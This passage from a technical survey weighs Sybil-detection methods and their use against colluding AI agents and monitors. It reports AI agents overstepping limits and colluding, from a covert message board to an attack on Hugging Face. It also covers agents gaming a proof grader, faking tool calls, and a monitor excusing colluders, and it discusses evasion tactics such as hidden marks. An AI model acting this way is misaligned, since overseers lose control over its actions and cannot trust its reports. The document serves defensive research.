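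SybilBelief is much less sensitive to wrong labels than SybilRank, because each node combines evidence from all its neighbours, and the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. In one synthetic test, 49% of the known nodes had the wrong label, and SybilBelief accepted only about three times as many Sybils as it did with correct labels. However, tolerating wrong labels doesn't mean it tolerates attack edges, and Gong and colleagues advise against using such methods on friendships like those on RenRen.

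In the version of the 20-agent graph with 30 attack edges, each colluder has five honest neighbours and two colluding ones. Even if the detector already knew which of its neighbours were colluders, the formula would give odds of 9³, or 729 to 1, that the colluder is honest. Outside evidence giving a 90% probability that it is a colluder would only reduce those odds to 81 to 1.

One remedy is to trust all links less. With w = 0.6, the same outside evidence lowers the probability that the colluder is honest to 27%. But weaker links also carry less information between honest nodes. In Gong and colleagues' tests, SybilBelief worked well only when w was above about 0.65.

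A better remedy is to lower w only for the suspicious links. If w is 0.5 for the colluder's five attack edges, they have no effect. The two links to other colluders and the outside evidence then give odds of 729 to 1 that the agent is a colluder. *SybilFrame* works this way, with a separate prior for each node and each link. However, it is hard to tell which links are attack edges.

On Facebook, *SybilFrame* judged each link by how many friends the two users shared. It connected a copy of the network to the original with up to 20,000 attack edges, and its method remained almost perfectly accurate while the other methods failed. But the attack edges joined users at random, so the users they joined would rarely have friends in common. An attacker who befriended whole circles of friends would be harder to detect.

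The evidence from Twitter is more realistic. A classifier based on shared neighbours caught only 18% of attack edges there and wrongly flagged 10% of other links. *SybilFrame* therefore based its link priors on predictions about the accounts at each end. Much like the RenRen detector, the classifier that made those predictions used clustering, along with estimates of how often others accepted an account's requests and how often it accepted theirs.

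The table compares that classifier with the combined method at two settings. The last column is calculated from the 145,156 accounts that Twitter had suspended and about 19.2 million active ones.

| Method | Suspended accounts caught | Active accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that were suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 68.2% | 9.4% | 5% |
| With the graph | 66.5% | 8.0% | 6% |
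| Classifier alone, stricter setting | 58.4% | 8.5% | 5% |
| With the graph, stricter setting | 51.1% | 4.2% | 8% |

The classifier contributed more to detection than the graph did. At the stricter setting, adding the graph halved the number of false alarms but also lost an eighth of the Sybils that the classifier had caught. About eleven out of twelve flagged accounts, or roughly 800,000, were still active on Twitter. Some of these were Sybils that Twitter had missed, but there were far too many accounts to suspend without further checks.

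The combined method was much more useful as a ranking. Twitter had suspended 552 of the 1,000 accounts that the method ranked most suspicious, compared with about 16 of SybilRank's top 1,000. An operator with time to inspect 1,000 accounts would find many Sybils.

*SybilFrame* argues that attackers would struggle to evade both parts. To imitate honest accounts' acceptance rates and clustering, Sybils would have to link to each other, which would make them detectable from the graph. The same reasoning applies to the RenRen check, and in both cases it depends on honest users rejecting most requests. *SybilFrame* did not test this reasoning against an attacker who adapts.

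Wang, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Structure-based Sybil Detection in Social Networks via Local Rule-based Propagation*, showed that random-walk methods and belief propagation both repeatedly update a node's score from its neighbours' scores and any prior knowledge about the node. Their rule, SybilSCAR, simplifies SybilBelief's so that the scores converge under known conditions. On a Twitter network of 41.7 million users, 95.8% of the 10,000 accounts that SybilSCAR ranked most suspicious were Sybils, against 77.5% for SybilBelief and 0.33% for SybilRank.

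SybilBelief did far better in this test than in the one in *SybilFrame*, where it labelled every account a Sybil. The two tests used different Twitter data, and a ranking can be good even if the cut-off for labelling accounts is badly wrong. So SybilBelief's failure in the earlier test doesn't show that belief propagation is useless on Twitter.

SybilSCAR still assumes that attack edges are relatively few. Wang and colleagues measure this by the share of all links that are not attack edges, but that share can be high even when Sybils link mostly to honest accounts. In the Twitter network that *SybilFrame* studied, the share was 93% because honest accounts vastly outnumbered Sybils, yet about 91% of the Sybils' own link ends belonged to attack edges.

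### Predicting who accepts Sybils

An operator can look for the honest users who accept suspicious links, rather than for the links themselves. Boshmaf and colleagues call these users victims. Their system, Íntegro, predicts who the victims are and then runs SybilRank on a graph in which the victims' links have lower weights.

Íntegro predicts which real users will accept friend requests from fake accounts. It uses simple facts about a user's account, such as the number of friends and how long the account has existed, and learns from real users who accepted or rejected requests from known fakes. These victims are easier to predict reliably than fakes because an attacker can make a fake account look genuine but has no control over a victim's profile.

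If p(u) is the predicted probability that user u is a victim, the link between u and v has the weight

w(u, v) = min{1, 2 × (1 − max{p(u), p(v)})}

when either probability is at least 0.5, and 1 otherwise. A link to a user with a victim probability of 0.95 therefore has a weight of 0.1. Trust flows along links in proportion to their weights, so little of it reaches the fakes through such a user.

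Íntegro's guarantee is the same as SybilRank's, except that the total weight of the attack edges replaces their number. If the predictor gives everyone a probability of 0.5, all weights are 1 and Íntegro is identical to SybilRank. The guarantee still assumes that the honest region mixes fast and that attackers choose at random among the victims.

Íntegro works best when a few users provide most of the attack edges. Suppose five lenient agents in the 20-agent graph provide all 30 attack edges, and the predictor gives each a victim probability of 0.95. The attack edges then have a total weight of 3 instead of 30. The colluders' conductance falls from 0.71 to 3 / 15, or 0.20, so they stand out again. If the predictor misses two of the five lenient agents, the attack edges weigh 13.8 and the conductance is 0.53, so most of the signal is hidden.

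Íntegro's result on Tuenti, 95% precision against SybilRank's 43%, is the best evidence for any of these methods in real use, because it comes from fake accounts that the company had not yet removed. But an attacker who knows how the predictor works could befriend users who don't look like victims. Fewer of the attacker's requests would be accepted, but the resulting links would keep their full weight. The method also harms honest users who look like victims, because it reduces the weight of all their links, including genuine friendships.

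Wang and colleagues add that Íntegro can't use known Sybils when it ranks accounts, and that it is sensitive to wrong labels among its trusted seeds. It also doesn't cover attackers who take over real accounts, a problem Boshmaf and colleagues leave to other systems.

### Checking whether a node fits its position

Schonebeck and colleagues allow attackers unlimited attack edges, provided that most honest nodes refuse all of them. They call a node compromisable if Sybils can link to it freely, and trustworthy otherwise. The method works without information about which nodes are compromisable. It relies on honest nodes having positions in a space and linking mainly to others nearby.

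In a social network, a person's position might reflect where they live, their income and their politics. A Sybil can get plenty of links, but only to compromisable nodes, which are scattered around the space. So it will lack the dense set of nearby links that an honest node in the same position would have.

Suppose honest nodes link to 30% of the nodes near them, and 10% of honest nodes are compromisable. In a neighbourhood of 100 honest nodes, an honest node would have about 30 links and a Sybil at most about 10. Even thousands of links elsewhere wouldn't help the Sybil pass.

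The paper defines the problem as a game between an attacker and a detector:

1. Each pair of honest nodes less than 3 units apart gets a link with probability p.
2. Each honest node becomes compromisable with probability ρ, independently of the others.
3. The attacker, who knows which nodes are compromisable, adds up to Σ Sybils at positions of its choice. It can add any links except those between Sybils and trustworthy nodes.
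4. The detector sees the graph and all the positions, and produces a whitelist. It loses if the list contains even one Sybil, and otherwise its score is the length of the list.

The detector tries to certify only the core, a connected part of the space where each node has at least Δ nodes within a distance of 1. It leaves out honest nodes in sparse areas, because they have too few neighbours to confirm their positions.

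The algorithm starts by choosing many starting points more than 2 units apart and removing nodes that have too few links nearby. It treats every node within a distance of 1 from each starting point as honest. It then checks every node within a distance of 2, keeps those linked to nearly a share p of the assumed honest group, and deletes the rest. Next it moves to a node in the area just checked and repeats the test there, so the whitelist spreads through the core.

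If there are no Sybils around the starting point, none can join later, because each new node has to pass a test against nodes already certified as honest. A starting point with Sybils nearby can produce a bad list, so the final whitelist includes only nodes certified from enough starting points. This voting step is essential and appears in the proof, but the printed algorithm omits it.

### How much the theorem guarantees

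The main result, Theorem 4.1, has two conditions. With a safety margin ε, the share of compromisable nodes must satisfy

ρ (1 + ε) / (1 − ε) < p,

so that honest nodes have clearly more nearby links than Sybils can get. The number of Sybils must satisfy

Σ < (1 − ε) p D V / (2 × 128^k) − (1 + ε) ρ n.

Here n is the number of honest nodes and k is the dimension of the space. D is the core's density, the smallest number of nodes within distance 1 of any core node. V is its volume, the largest number of core nodes that are all more than 2 units from one another. Under these conditions, the whitelist contains the whole core and no Sybils, with a probability that approaches 1 as neighbourhoods become denser.

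The second condition is far stricter than it looks. The unit neighbourhoods around V such nodes can't overlap, and each contains at least D nodes, so D × V is at most n. Even with ε close to zero, the right-hand side is positive only if

ρ < p / (2 × 128^k).

In one dimension, where the nodes lie along a line, this limit is p / 256. If honest nodes link to 20% of those nearby (p = 20%), fewer than 1 in 1,280 can be compromisable. In two dimensions, the limit is p / 32,768. With a million honest nodes in one dimension, p = 20% and ρ = 0.05%, the theorem covers fewer than 281 Sybils.

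These limits come from the proof, which uses a very cautious bound on how many starting points the attacker can spoil. The algorithm may work far beyond them, but Schonebeck and colleagues did not simulate an attack, so there is no evidence of how far.

A single trusted seed removes the need for the vote. The guarantee then holds for any number of Sybils in any dimension, but the first condition becomes stricter because p³ replaces p. If we ignore the safety margin, the two versions tolerate the following shares of compromisable nodes.

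| Share of nearby nodes that honest nodes link to (p) | Limit without a seed, in one dimension | Limit with a seed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 12.5% |

The seed helps whenever p is above 1/16, or about 6%. But on Twitter, about 10% of honest accounts had at least one Sybil neighbour. Even with a seed, honest nodes would have to link to 46% of the nodes near them to tolerate that many compromisable nodes. Compromisable accounts are also unlikely to be spread at random, since celebrities and others who follow back readily may belong to the same circles. A neighbourhood with many of them could let Sybils in even if the overall share is low, and Schonebeck and colleagues acknowledge that one such neighbourhood can be enough to admit any number.

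The theorem also requires dense neighbourhoods. In a network of 10,000 nodes, its probability bound is uninformative unless p × Δ, the expected number of links to nodes within a distance of 1, is above about 74. In the paper's four real networks, users average fewer than 50 links in total.

### How many nodes real networks could certify

Those four networks came from Facebook, Twitter, Wikipedia and the review site Epinions. Schonebeck and colleagues repeatedly removed nodes with fewer than six links and placed the rest in a space of two to five dimensions, using only the pattern of links. They then measured the largest connected group of nodes that each had at least ten others nearby and linked to a required share of them.

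On Facebook, this core contained 34% of all users when the required share was 10%, and about 19% when it was 20%. On Epinions, it contained only about 2% of users, even with a required share of 5%. The paper suggests that the core was so small on Epinions because its users have few links.

The positions do reflect real structure in these networks. After the researchers rewired the links at random, the core at a required share of 20% shrank to 2.2% of the remaining nodes on Wikipedia and to less than 0.5% on the other three networks. An attacker who links to random users would produce connections more like the rewired ones.

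But the percentages count every node that fits the model, including nodes that the theorem would not certify. With ten nodes nearby and a required share of 20%, a node needs only two nearby links to fit, far fewer than the 74 that the bound requires. Lowering the required share increases coverage but weakens security. On Facebook, lowering it from 20% to 10% nearly doubles the core but cuts the share of compromisable nodes that the seeded version could tolerate from 0.8% to 0.1%.

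The least realistic assumption is that the detector knows every node's true distance from the others. Schonebeck and colleagues calculated positions from networks they treated as free of Sybils. In an attacked network, the Sybils' links could shift the calculated positions of honest nodes as well as Sybils. They say it is unclear whether anyone can recover positions reliably in that case, and suggest using facts about the nodes themselves. Such facts would help only if the attacker couldn't fake them.

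## Which assumptions hold among AI agents and AI monitors

Researchers designed these detectors for people on social networks and in peer-to-peer systems. Some of the assumptions are weaker for AI agents, because an agent can earn honest approvals with little effort, and copies of one model can all change their behaviour at about the same time. But a company that runs its own agents has advantages that social networks lacked, such as detailed logs and control over who reviews whom.

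### What a link to an honest agent costs

Honest RenRen users turned down most friend requests from fake accounts. A colluding agent can do much better, because it earns approvals with its work. In the earlier example, honest reviewers approved about 87% of sound work, 20% of faulty work, and 70% of all work. If a capable colluder submits sound work nine times out of ten and harmful work the tenth time, honest reviewers approve 0.9 × 87% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 80%, which is higher than the average honest agent's rate. A check on acceptance rates would not flag this colluder, even if it had no links to other colluders.

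Charging for links helps somewhat. Ramji and colleagues calculate the cost of links in a market where agents pay for services. An attacker that pays one of its own addresses loses only the transaction fee, because it keeps the money. Paying an honest provider costs it the fee plus the full price. It can't forge a payment from an honest buyer. Each chain of payments behind a rating therefore starts with the buyer, goes to a provider it already uses, then to another customer of that provider, and ends at the new provider. In the strictest version, the rating is the largest amount that could flow along all these chains together, so it can't exceed what the buyer has spent with its known providers.

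The strictest version often leaves many providers tied at the maximum. For 23.6% of buyers, the top-ranked provider in a looser version was the one they chose next, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers.

All versions assume that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses. An attacker can break this assumption by running a cheap, decent service until it has customers. The median payment in the data was one cent, so buyers have little reason to be careful about trying a new provider.

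*AgentValve* (2026), another design for open markets, limits the use of each link by giving it a finite capacity, which represents how much one agent trusts another. A pending payment reserves part of that capacity until the sender gives feedback. In code review, the equivalent would be to let approvals of small fixes count only towards permission to make other small fixes. This would limit the harm from a colluder that builds a good record on easy work. It would not restore the bottleneck that conductance-based detectors rely on, because the colluder would still have its links.

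### Whether honest agents stay honest

In Schonebeck and colleagues' model, each honest node has an independent chance of being compromisable, meaning that Sybils can link to it freely. This independence may not hold among AI agents, because copies of one AI model with similar instructions may all respond alike to the same message. The share of honest agents that are compromisable could then be near zero for one message and near one for another.

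Suppose 10% of agents are compromisable on average. A neighbourhood of 100 independent agents will usually contain between 4 and 16 compromisable ones. If the agents are perfect copies, there is a 10% chance that all 100 are compromisable and a 90% chance that none are. The version of the theorem with a trusted seed tolerates a share of up to 12.5% when honest nodes link to half of the nodes near them. Perfect copies exceed that limit one time in ten, even though the average is below it. No honest agent is then left to refuse the colluders, and the detector could admit any number of them.

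Using different models may not restore independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) discusses the risks of having AI models write, defend and test the same software. It cites experiments in which inputs designed to fool one model also fooled others, to the extent that the models shared structure.

The largest documented case of AI agents misbehaving together occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but some discovered that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI's offices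 for six days and received about 1,300 transcripts.

About 1,200 agents used the improvised message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They mostly hoped to learn how the test was scored. When one agent confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, about 20% of the agents on the board were involved in the attack. Participation rose within hours, and over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period joined.

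Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR describes one that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

About 95% of the attackers were instances of one internal research model, which is consistent with the worry that copies of a model fail together. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. METR's transcripts of board users include 1,074 from the research model and 122 from Sol. If 5% of the 700 attackers ran on Sol, roughly 35 of the 122 Sol agents joined the attack, or 29%, compared with about 62% of the research model's agents. These figures are rounded, and the two groups may have had different tasks and running times, but they suggest that a second model would have made the population somewhat less uniform.

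A study at Google DeepMind had a more mixed result. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their instructions forbade cheating. In just under an hour, the agents solved 37 of the problems legitimately. Then one of them found a flaw in the grading program, which accepted a proof even if the agent had redefined the symbols in the conjecture to make it trivially true.

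The system put every accepted file in a library that all the agents could read, so the trick spread. After 27 minutes, no problems were left. In the end, 14% of the agents cheated, while about a quarter audited submissions, boycotted the cheating or filed complaints.

The DeepMind agents shared a model and a rule against cheating, yet some cheated and others did not. Each had its own persona and history in the run, which may be enough to make copies of a model behave differently. But the share that cheated may also have been low because many agents had not learned the trick before the problems ran out. With one run of each kind, it is hard to say which result is more typical.

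Both incidents spread through something that every agent could read. The DeepMind agents could copy the trick from a file without endorsing its author. In the Hugging Face attack, agents mostly helped others without asking for anything in return, and some wrecked their own runs to test an idea for the others. A graph of mutual endorsements would have shown little of either incident.

### What changes when most agents collude

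About 58% of the agents on the message board joined the attack. Those that joined were at most a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI launched, but most of the others never found the board, so nobody knows whether they would have joined.

The guarantees of SybilLimit and SybilRank don't strictly need an honest majority. But an honest majority matters a great deal for estimating the normal approval rate, because colluders' approvals of each other raise the estimate. Suppose honest agents approve 70% of everyone's work, and colluders do the same except that they always approve each other. With 6 colluders among 20 agents, the correction for leniency and quality predicts an approval rate of about 81% for a pair of colluders, which is 19 points below their actual rate of 100%. With 700 colluders among 1,200 agents, the prediction rises to 92%, and the gap shrinks to 8 points.

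Agents can also change sides faster than an operator can update a list of trusted seeds. Many agents that had joined the attack by the afternoon of 11 July were working on something else that morning. An operator that inspected them then and used them as seeds would have been spreading trust from attackers by the afternoon. Operators therefore need to recheck seeds often, particularly after an event that could affect every copy of a model at once, such as a new message on a shared board.

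### Agreement without coordination

Copies of one model agree with each other even if they never communicate. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) gave agents 50 forecasting questions and compared which ones each agent got wrong. The average correlation between the errors of two agents was 0.68 for the same model and 0.40 for different models. For N agents whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent agents that would carry the same information is

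N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Ten agents on one model are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents, and ten on different models to about 2.2. A market of ten honest copies answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, no better than one agent alone, which answered 70.2% correctly.

These correlations are higher than the 0.36 and 0.26 that Gorbett and colleagues measured when models judged claims, so the size of the effect depends on the task, but its direction is consistent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. It concludes that counting providers can overstate a system's diversity. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that errors become more correlated as models become more capable.

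Honest agents on the same model can look like colluders because they share blind spots, even in a count that covers only approvals of faulty work. An operator can tell the two apart by changing only the name on the work. A reviewer with a blind spot approves the flawed code whoever appears to have written it, while a colluder approves it only if it seems to come from a partner. People's friendships can't be tested this way, so the agent setting is easier in this respect. Colluders could get around the test by putting a hidden mark in their work and ignoring the name. An operator could check for this by having another model rewrite the code before review, which would remove many such marks.

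### Teams, pipelines and hubs

Trust can spread evenly through the honest region only if that region has no bottlenecks of its own. The best available data on large agent populations, from the agent social network Moltbook, give mixed evidence on this. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found that agents in one sample were 3.44 steps apart on average and divided fairly weakly into communities, with a modularity of 0.352. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found a similar modularity of 0.303 in the network of replies.

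*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) compared Moltbook's network with randomly rewired versions in which every agent kept its original number of links. Modularity was substantially higher in the real network, which had a few large communities.

None of these figures shows that trust would spread quickly. Short distances are weak evidence, because distances can be short even when only one link joins two large regions. Replies also aren't endorsements, and since relatively few people ran Moltbook's agents, many of the nodes may be Sybils.

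Keeping only mutual links would retain only about one in nine of the connected pairs in Moltbook's reply data. Only 19.7% of replies from one agent to another had a counterpart in the other direction, compared with 30–70% for similar links on some human networks. Out of every 100 directed links, about 20 form 10 mutual pairs, and the other 80 each connect a pair in one direction only.

Work teams can be far more regular than social networks. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team at Anthropic with one lead agent and 999 helpers. If approvals in such a team ran only between the lead and the helpers, no two honest helpers would be linked, and any group of them would have a conductance of 1. Six helpers that also formed a ring would have 6 links to each other and 6 to the lead, for a conductance of 6 / 18, or 0.33, and would be easy to find.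 But helpers that legitimately work together on part of a problem would produce the same pattern.

The operator can also improve mixing by assigning reviews across teams, though this has a drawback. In the example of the two separate honest teams of seven, each with one attack edge from a ring of six colluders, each team has a conductance of 0.02 and the ring has 0.14. If each honest agent also exchanges endorsements with one member of the other team, the seven new links raise each team's conductance to 8 / 50, or 0.16, and the ring becomes the most closed group.

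But if the operator doesn't know who the colluders are, it has to give them outside reviewers too. If each colluder gets one, the ring can earn six more attack edges through decent work. If three of these lead to each team, the ring's conductance rises to 8 / 20, or 0.40, and the teams' to only 11 / 53, or 0.21, so the honest teams are again the most closed groups. Cross-team reviews are still useful because they provide approval rates from outsiders, but they can't be relied on to make conductance single out the ring.

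### Small teams and large markets

SybilLimit's guarantee is too loose for a team of 20. Ignoring constants, it allows up to log n Sybils to be accepted per attack edge. With two attack edges, that limit is 2 × ln 20, or about six, so all six colluders could be accepted.

A larger population doesn't help against a ring of the same size. With 1,000 agents and two attack edges, the bound is about 14 colluders. The bound is useful only when colluders greatly outnumber their attack edges. In a population of 1,200 with 700 colluders, it excludes some of them only if there are fewer than about 99 attack edges, or one for every seven colluders. Agents that work together every day would quickly form more attack edges than that.

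For a small team, losing the guarantee is less serious than it sounds, because a computer can check every possible group and a person can read the records of the few that look suspicious. But the team still has no assurance about cases that nobody has tried.

The theory needs a large market, and registration counts overstate the size of open agent markets. Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 agents registered under ERC-8004 on three blockchains, but only about 12,000 of them (7%) had a valid registration file with at least one working service address. The share was 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base.

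### What operators have and social networks lacked

Control over who reviews whom is probably the operator's greatest advantage, because it limits the damage from even undetected collusion. If the operator assigns reviewers at random, colluders can't arrange to review each other's work. The table gives the probability that all the required reviewers of a colluder's work are also colluders.

| Agents | Colluders | One approval required | Two approvals required |
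|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 26% | 5.8% |
| 200 | 6 | 2.5% | 0.05% |
| 1,200 | 700 | 58% | 34% |

Random assignment works well against a small colluding ring but poorly when most agents collude. It also leaves approval rates as the only evidence in the graph, but these are easier to interpret because nobody has to work out why two agents were paired.

Operators also have far better records of their agents' activity than a social network has of its users' friendships, though the records can still have gaps. In a random sample of 100 board messages, METR traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them. Its data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest was lost when the agents' computing environments reset.

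The agents also faked some tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, so that the transcript listed one command while the agent ran another. METR found only small tests of this kind, but a more skilful version might have been harder to notice. Even intact logs are expensive to read. METR spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits on analysing this incident.

In principle, a company knows the identities of its agents, but names on the message board were not reliable, and one agent accidentally posted under another's name. At least 19 agents then published cryptographic keys so that others could verify their messages. METR could still match nearly all messages to agents because it had OpenAI's transcripts, but an investigator with only the board would have had to trust the names.

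Operators can also verify their trusted seeds, but how well they can do so depends on the kind of work the seeds do. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks ways to check an AI system's output, with formal proof checkers at the top, followed by executable tests and physical experiments, and a model's own opinion near the bottom. It cites the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, who found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell its correct results from its flawed ones. Even a sound proof checker doesn't protect the rest of the grading process. In the DeepMind study, Lean was sound, but the grader around it let agents change the statement they had to prove.

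The operator also needs to choose seeds by how they review, not by the quality of their own work, because a colluder may write excellent code and still approve anything its partners submit. To test a candidate, the operator can submit deliberately faulty work under several colleagues' names and see whether the candidate rejects it. In a team of 20, five names chosen at random include a given partner only 26% of the time. If the candidate belongs to a ring of six, they include at least one partner 83% of the time. Testing the candidate with all 19 names is safer, and it is practical for software agents.

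### Closed deployments and open marketplaces

These advantages mostly apply to closed deployments, in which one organisation runs all the agents. In the team that Martin describes, 1,000 agents reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access and reached the shared code repository and database only through one gateway. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions offline. When the list of agents is fixed, outsiders can't add Sybils, so an operator can concentrate on collusion.

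Detection is simpler still in a deployment where agents are not supposed to interact, because the expected number of links is zero. Any link between two agents is worth investigating, and there's no need to compute conductance. Agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym run were not supposed to interact, but they communicated through a package store that nobody had intended as a channel, so a graph of approved channels would have had no links. The graph needs to include every service that agents can both write to and read from.

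Open marketplaces lack most of this. Anyone can register, no one assigns reviewers, and each buyer has only a partial view. Xiong and colleagues estimate that faking a reputation under ERC-8004 cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Reviewers flagged as Sybils affected the displayed ratings of 26.4% of rated agents on Ethereum and 96.2% on Base.

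Ownership records help only a little. The top 1% of wallets owned more than half of all agents on Ethereum and Base, so grouping agents by wallet would merge many of them. On BNB Smart Chain, the top 1% owned 12.1%. Either ownership is more spread out there or some owners use many wallets, and the ownership figures alone don't show which. Identities are just as uncertain on websites that agents take over. On the German wiki that Murtuza analysed, agents posted about 18,000 times under more than 3,700 names.

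The original Sybil setting therefore resembles open marketplaces more than companies' own agent teams. In a marketplace, identities are easy to create, populations are large and payments make some links costly, so methods based on trusted paths are useful there. A company can answer many of the same questions more directly through ownership records and controlled assignment, so a graph is mainly useful for finding pairs or groups that deserve a closer look.

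### Monitors outside the graph and inside it

A monitor is an AI system or program that reviews agents' behaviour and raises alarms. A monitor that only reads the logs stays outside the endorsement graph, so agents can't gain its trust by exchanging approvals with it. It can also examine the work itself. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), the strongest AI auditors tested caught most misconduct in agents' transcripts at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

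A monitor can be outside the graph and still not be independent of the agents. Hall and Thompson leave open whether a model can fairly audit other models from the same company. METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the Hugging Face transcripts, although instances of Sol had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a Hugging Face repository under an innocent description. The first instance of Sol to analyse the change didn't make clear that it was malicious. A second instance suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from the other agents on the board. It was treating the colluders' endorsement as a reason to excuse the colluder. METR found no sign that Sol had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed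 a lie.

A monitor becomes a node in the graph if its clearances count as endorsements, or if it reviews work alongside the agents it watches. Adding even an honest monitor can hide colluders. If one joins the 20-agent graph and links to every agent, the six colluders have eight attack edges instead of two, and their conductance rises from 0.14 to 0.40 (8 / 20).

Using this monitor as the only trusted seed makes matters worse. In the first round of SybilRank, the monitor splits its trust equally among the agents, so the colluders get 30%. They have only 20 link ends, while the honest agents have 100, so dividing by link counts makes the colluders' average score about twice the honest agents'. More rounds would bring the scores closer together, but the monitor's trust reaches the colluders directly, with no bottleneck to slow it.

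If the monitor also colludes, the group has seven members, 12 internal links and 16 attack edges. Its conductance is 16 / 40, again 0.40. An operator can't tell from this number whether an honest monitor has cleared everyone or a dishonest one has joined the colluding group.

A graph of monitors that check each other is too small for any of the guarantees to hold, and ten monitors running on one model may provide little more independent judgement than one monitor. It is better to leave monitors out of the endorsement graph and attach each alarm to the agent it concerns, as SybilBelief does with outside evidence. The operator can then test each monitor as it would test a seed, by planting known misconduct in the records of agents on the monitor's own model and agents on other models, and comparing how often the monitor raises an alarm for each group.

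## What tests on language-model agents have found

Most evidence for graph-based detection comes from people's accounts on social networks, but a few studies have tested related methods on language-model agents. The most direct test is GroupGuard, by Tao and colleagues. It looks for colluders in a graph of supportive messages and then questions the suspected agents.

### GroupGuard and its attackers

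In the standard set-up, five agents, two of them attackers, have up to three rounds to agree on an answer. The questions come from five public test sets in general knowledge, school mathematics and programming. Every agent has a role, such as coordinator or evaluator. The attackers' instructions also include a secret mission, the accomplice's identity and a list of tactics.

In the false-consensus attack, the two attackers push a wrong answer by promptly endorsing each other's statements, announcing early that the team agrees, and politely dismissing anyone who objects. In targeted suppression they undermine one agent's credibility, and in group exclusion they reject whatever outsiders suggest. Coordination made the attackers more effective. False consensus led teams to the wrong answer in 46% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 32% to 47% when two attackers spread false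 claims independently.

To detect these attacks, GroupGuard combines an auditor model's labels for the messages (support, question or information) from all rounds into a graph. For false consensus, it takes the support links and looks for communities, which may overlap. Each community C gets a suspicion score, the average of two quantities:

loyalty = total strength of support within C / (|C| × (|C| − 1))

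aggression = total strength of questioning from C to outsiders / (|C| × number of outsiders)

Suppose strengths run from 0 to 1. Two attackers that always endorse each other have a loyalty of 1. If they question the three outsiders at half strength, their aggression is 0.5 and their score is 0.75. If they stop questioning anyone, their score falls to 0.5, the same as that of two honest agents that always agree with each other and don't question the others. Colluders that approve each other's code don't need to question outsiders, so the aggression half of the score wouldn't help to find them.

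### How much the graph contributed

The graph stage alone was 63.4% accurate on the false-consensus attack. That may be barely better than labeling all five agents honest, which would score 60% if accuracy is measured per agent, because three of the five are honest.

Also testing the suspected agents with multiple-choice questions about conduct at work raised accuracy to 83.2%. In one question, a colleague points out a missing check in the agent's code. The most innocent answer is to thank the colleague and add the check. The most suspicious is to recruit supporters and claim that the team has already settled the matter.

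GroupGuard selects the questions that best separate attackers from honest agents in simulations where it knows which are which. This step needs labelled agents, although Tao and colleagues call the method training-free. The questions may work mainly because the attackers are instructed to manipulate colleagues and stay in that role when they answer. A colluder that only does favours for one partner might answer as an honest agent would.

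Tao and colleagues compared the full system with *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier detector that also uses a graph. G-Safeguard trains a graph neural network, a model that updates its description of each node using those of the node's neighbours. The network takes in the text of the agents' messages and who sent them to whom, and after each round it estimates the probability that each agent is under attack. The table gives average accuracy over the five test sets.

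| Attack | Agents' model | GroupGuard | G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| False consensus | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| False consensus | Qwen3-32B | 82.6% | 81.6% |
| False consensus | Qwen3-235B | 71.2% | 72.1% |
| Targeted suppression | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.4% | 85.2% |
| Targeted suppression | Qwen3-32B | 75.8% | 73.7% |
| Targeted suppression | Qwen3-235B | 71.4% | 70.5% |
| Group exclusion | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.0% | 86.0% |
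| Group exclusion | Qwen3-32B | 75.6% | 75.3% |
| Group exclusion | Qwen3-235B | 85.4% | 83.0% |

GroupGuard is ahead of G-Safeguard in eight of the nine rows, but never by more than 2.4 points. With 100 questions from each test set, the sampling error of a single average is nearly 2 points, so the two systems are about equally good. Unlike GroupGuard, G-Safeguard needs a large set of labelled attacks for training.

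A third system, AutoDefense, has several agents analyse the intentions behind the messages without using a graph. It scored between 54% and 79%, and G-Safeguard scored 5 to 20 points higher in every row. This gap is better evidence for using the graph than GroupGuard's 63.4%, although G-Safeguard's training may account for some of it.

GroupGuard would raise many false alarms in a larger deployment. In tests on false consensus, it caught 86% to 91% of attackers, and 78% to 83% of the agents it flagged were attackers. If 40% of the agents it judged were attackers, it must have flagged about 15% of the honest ones.

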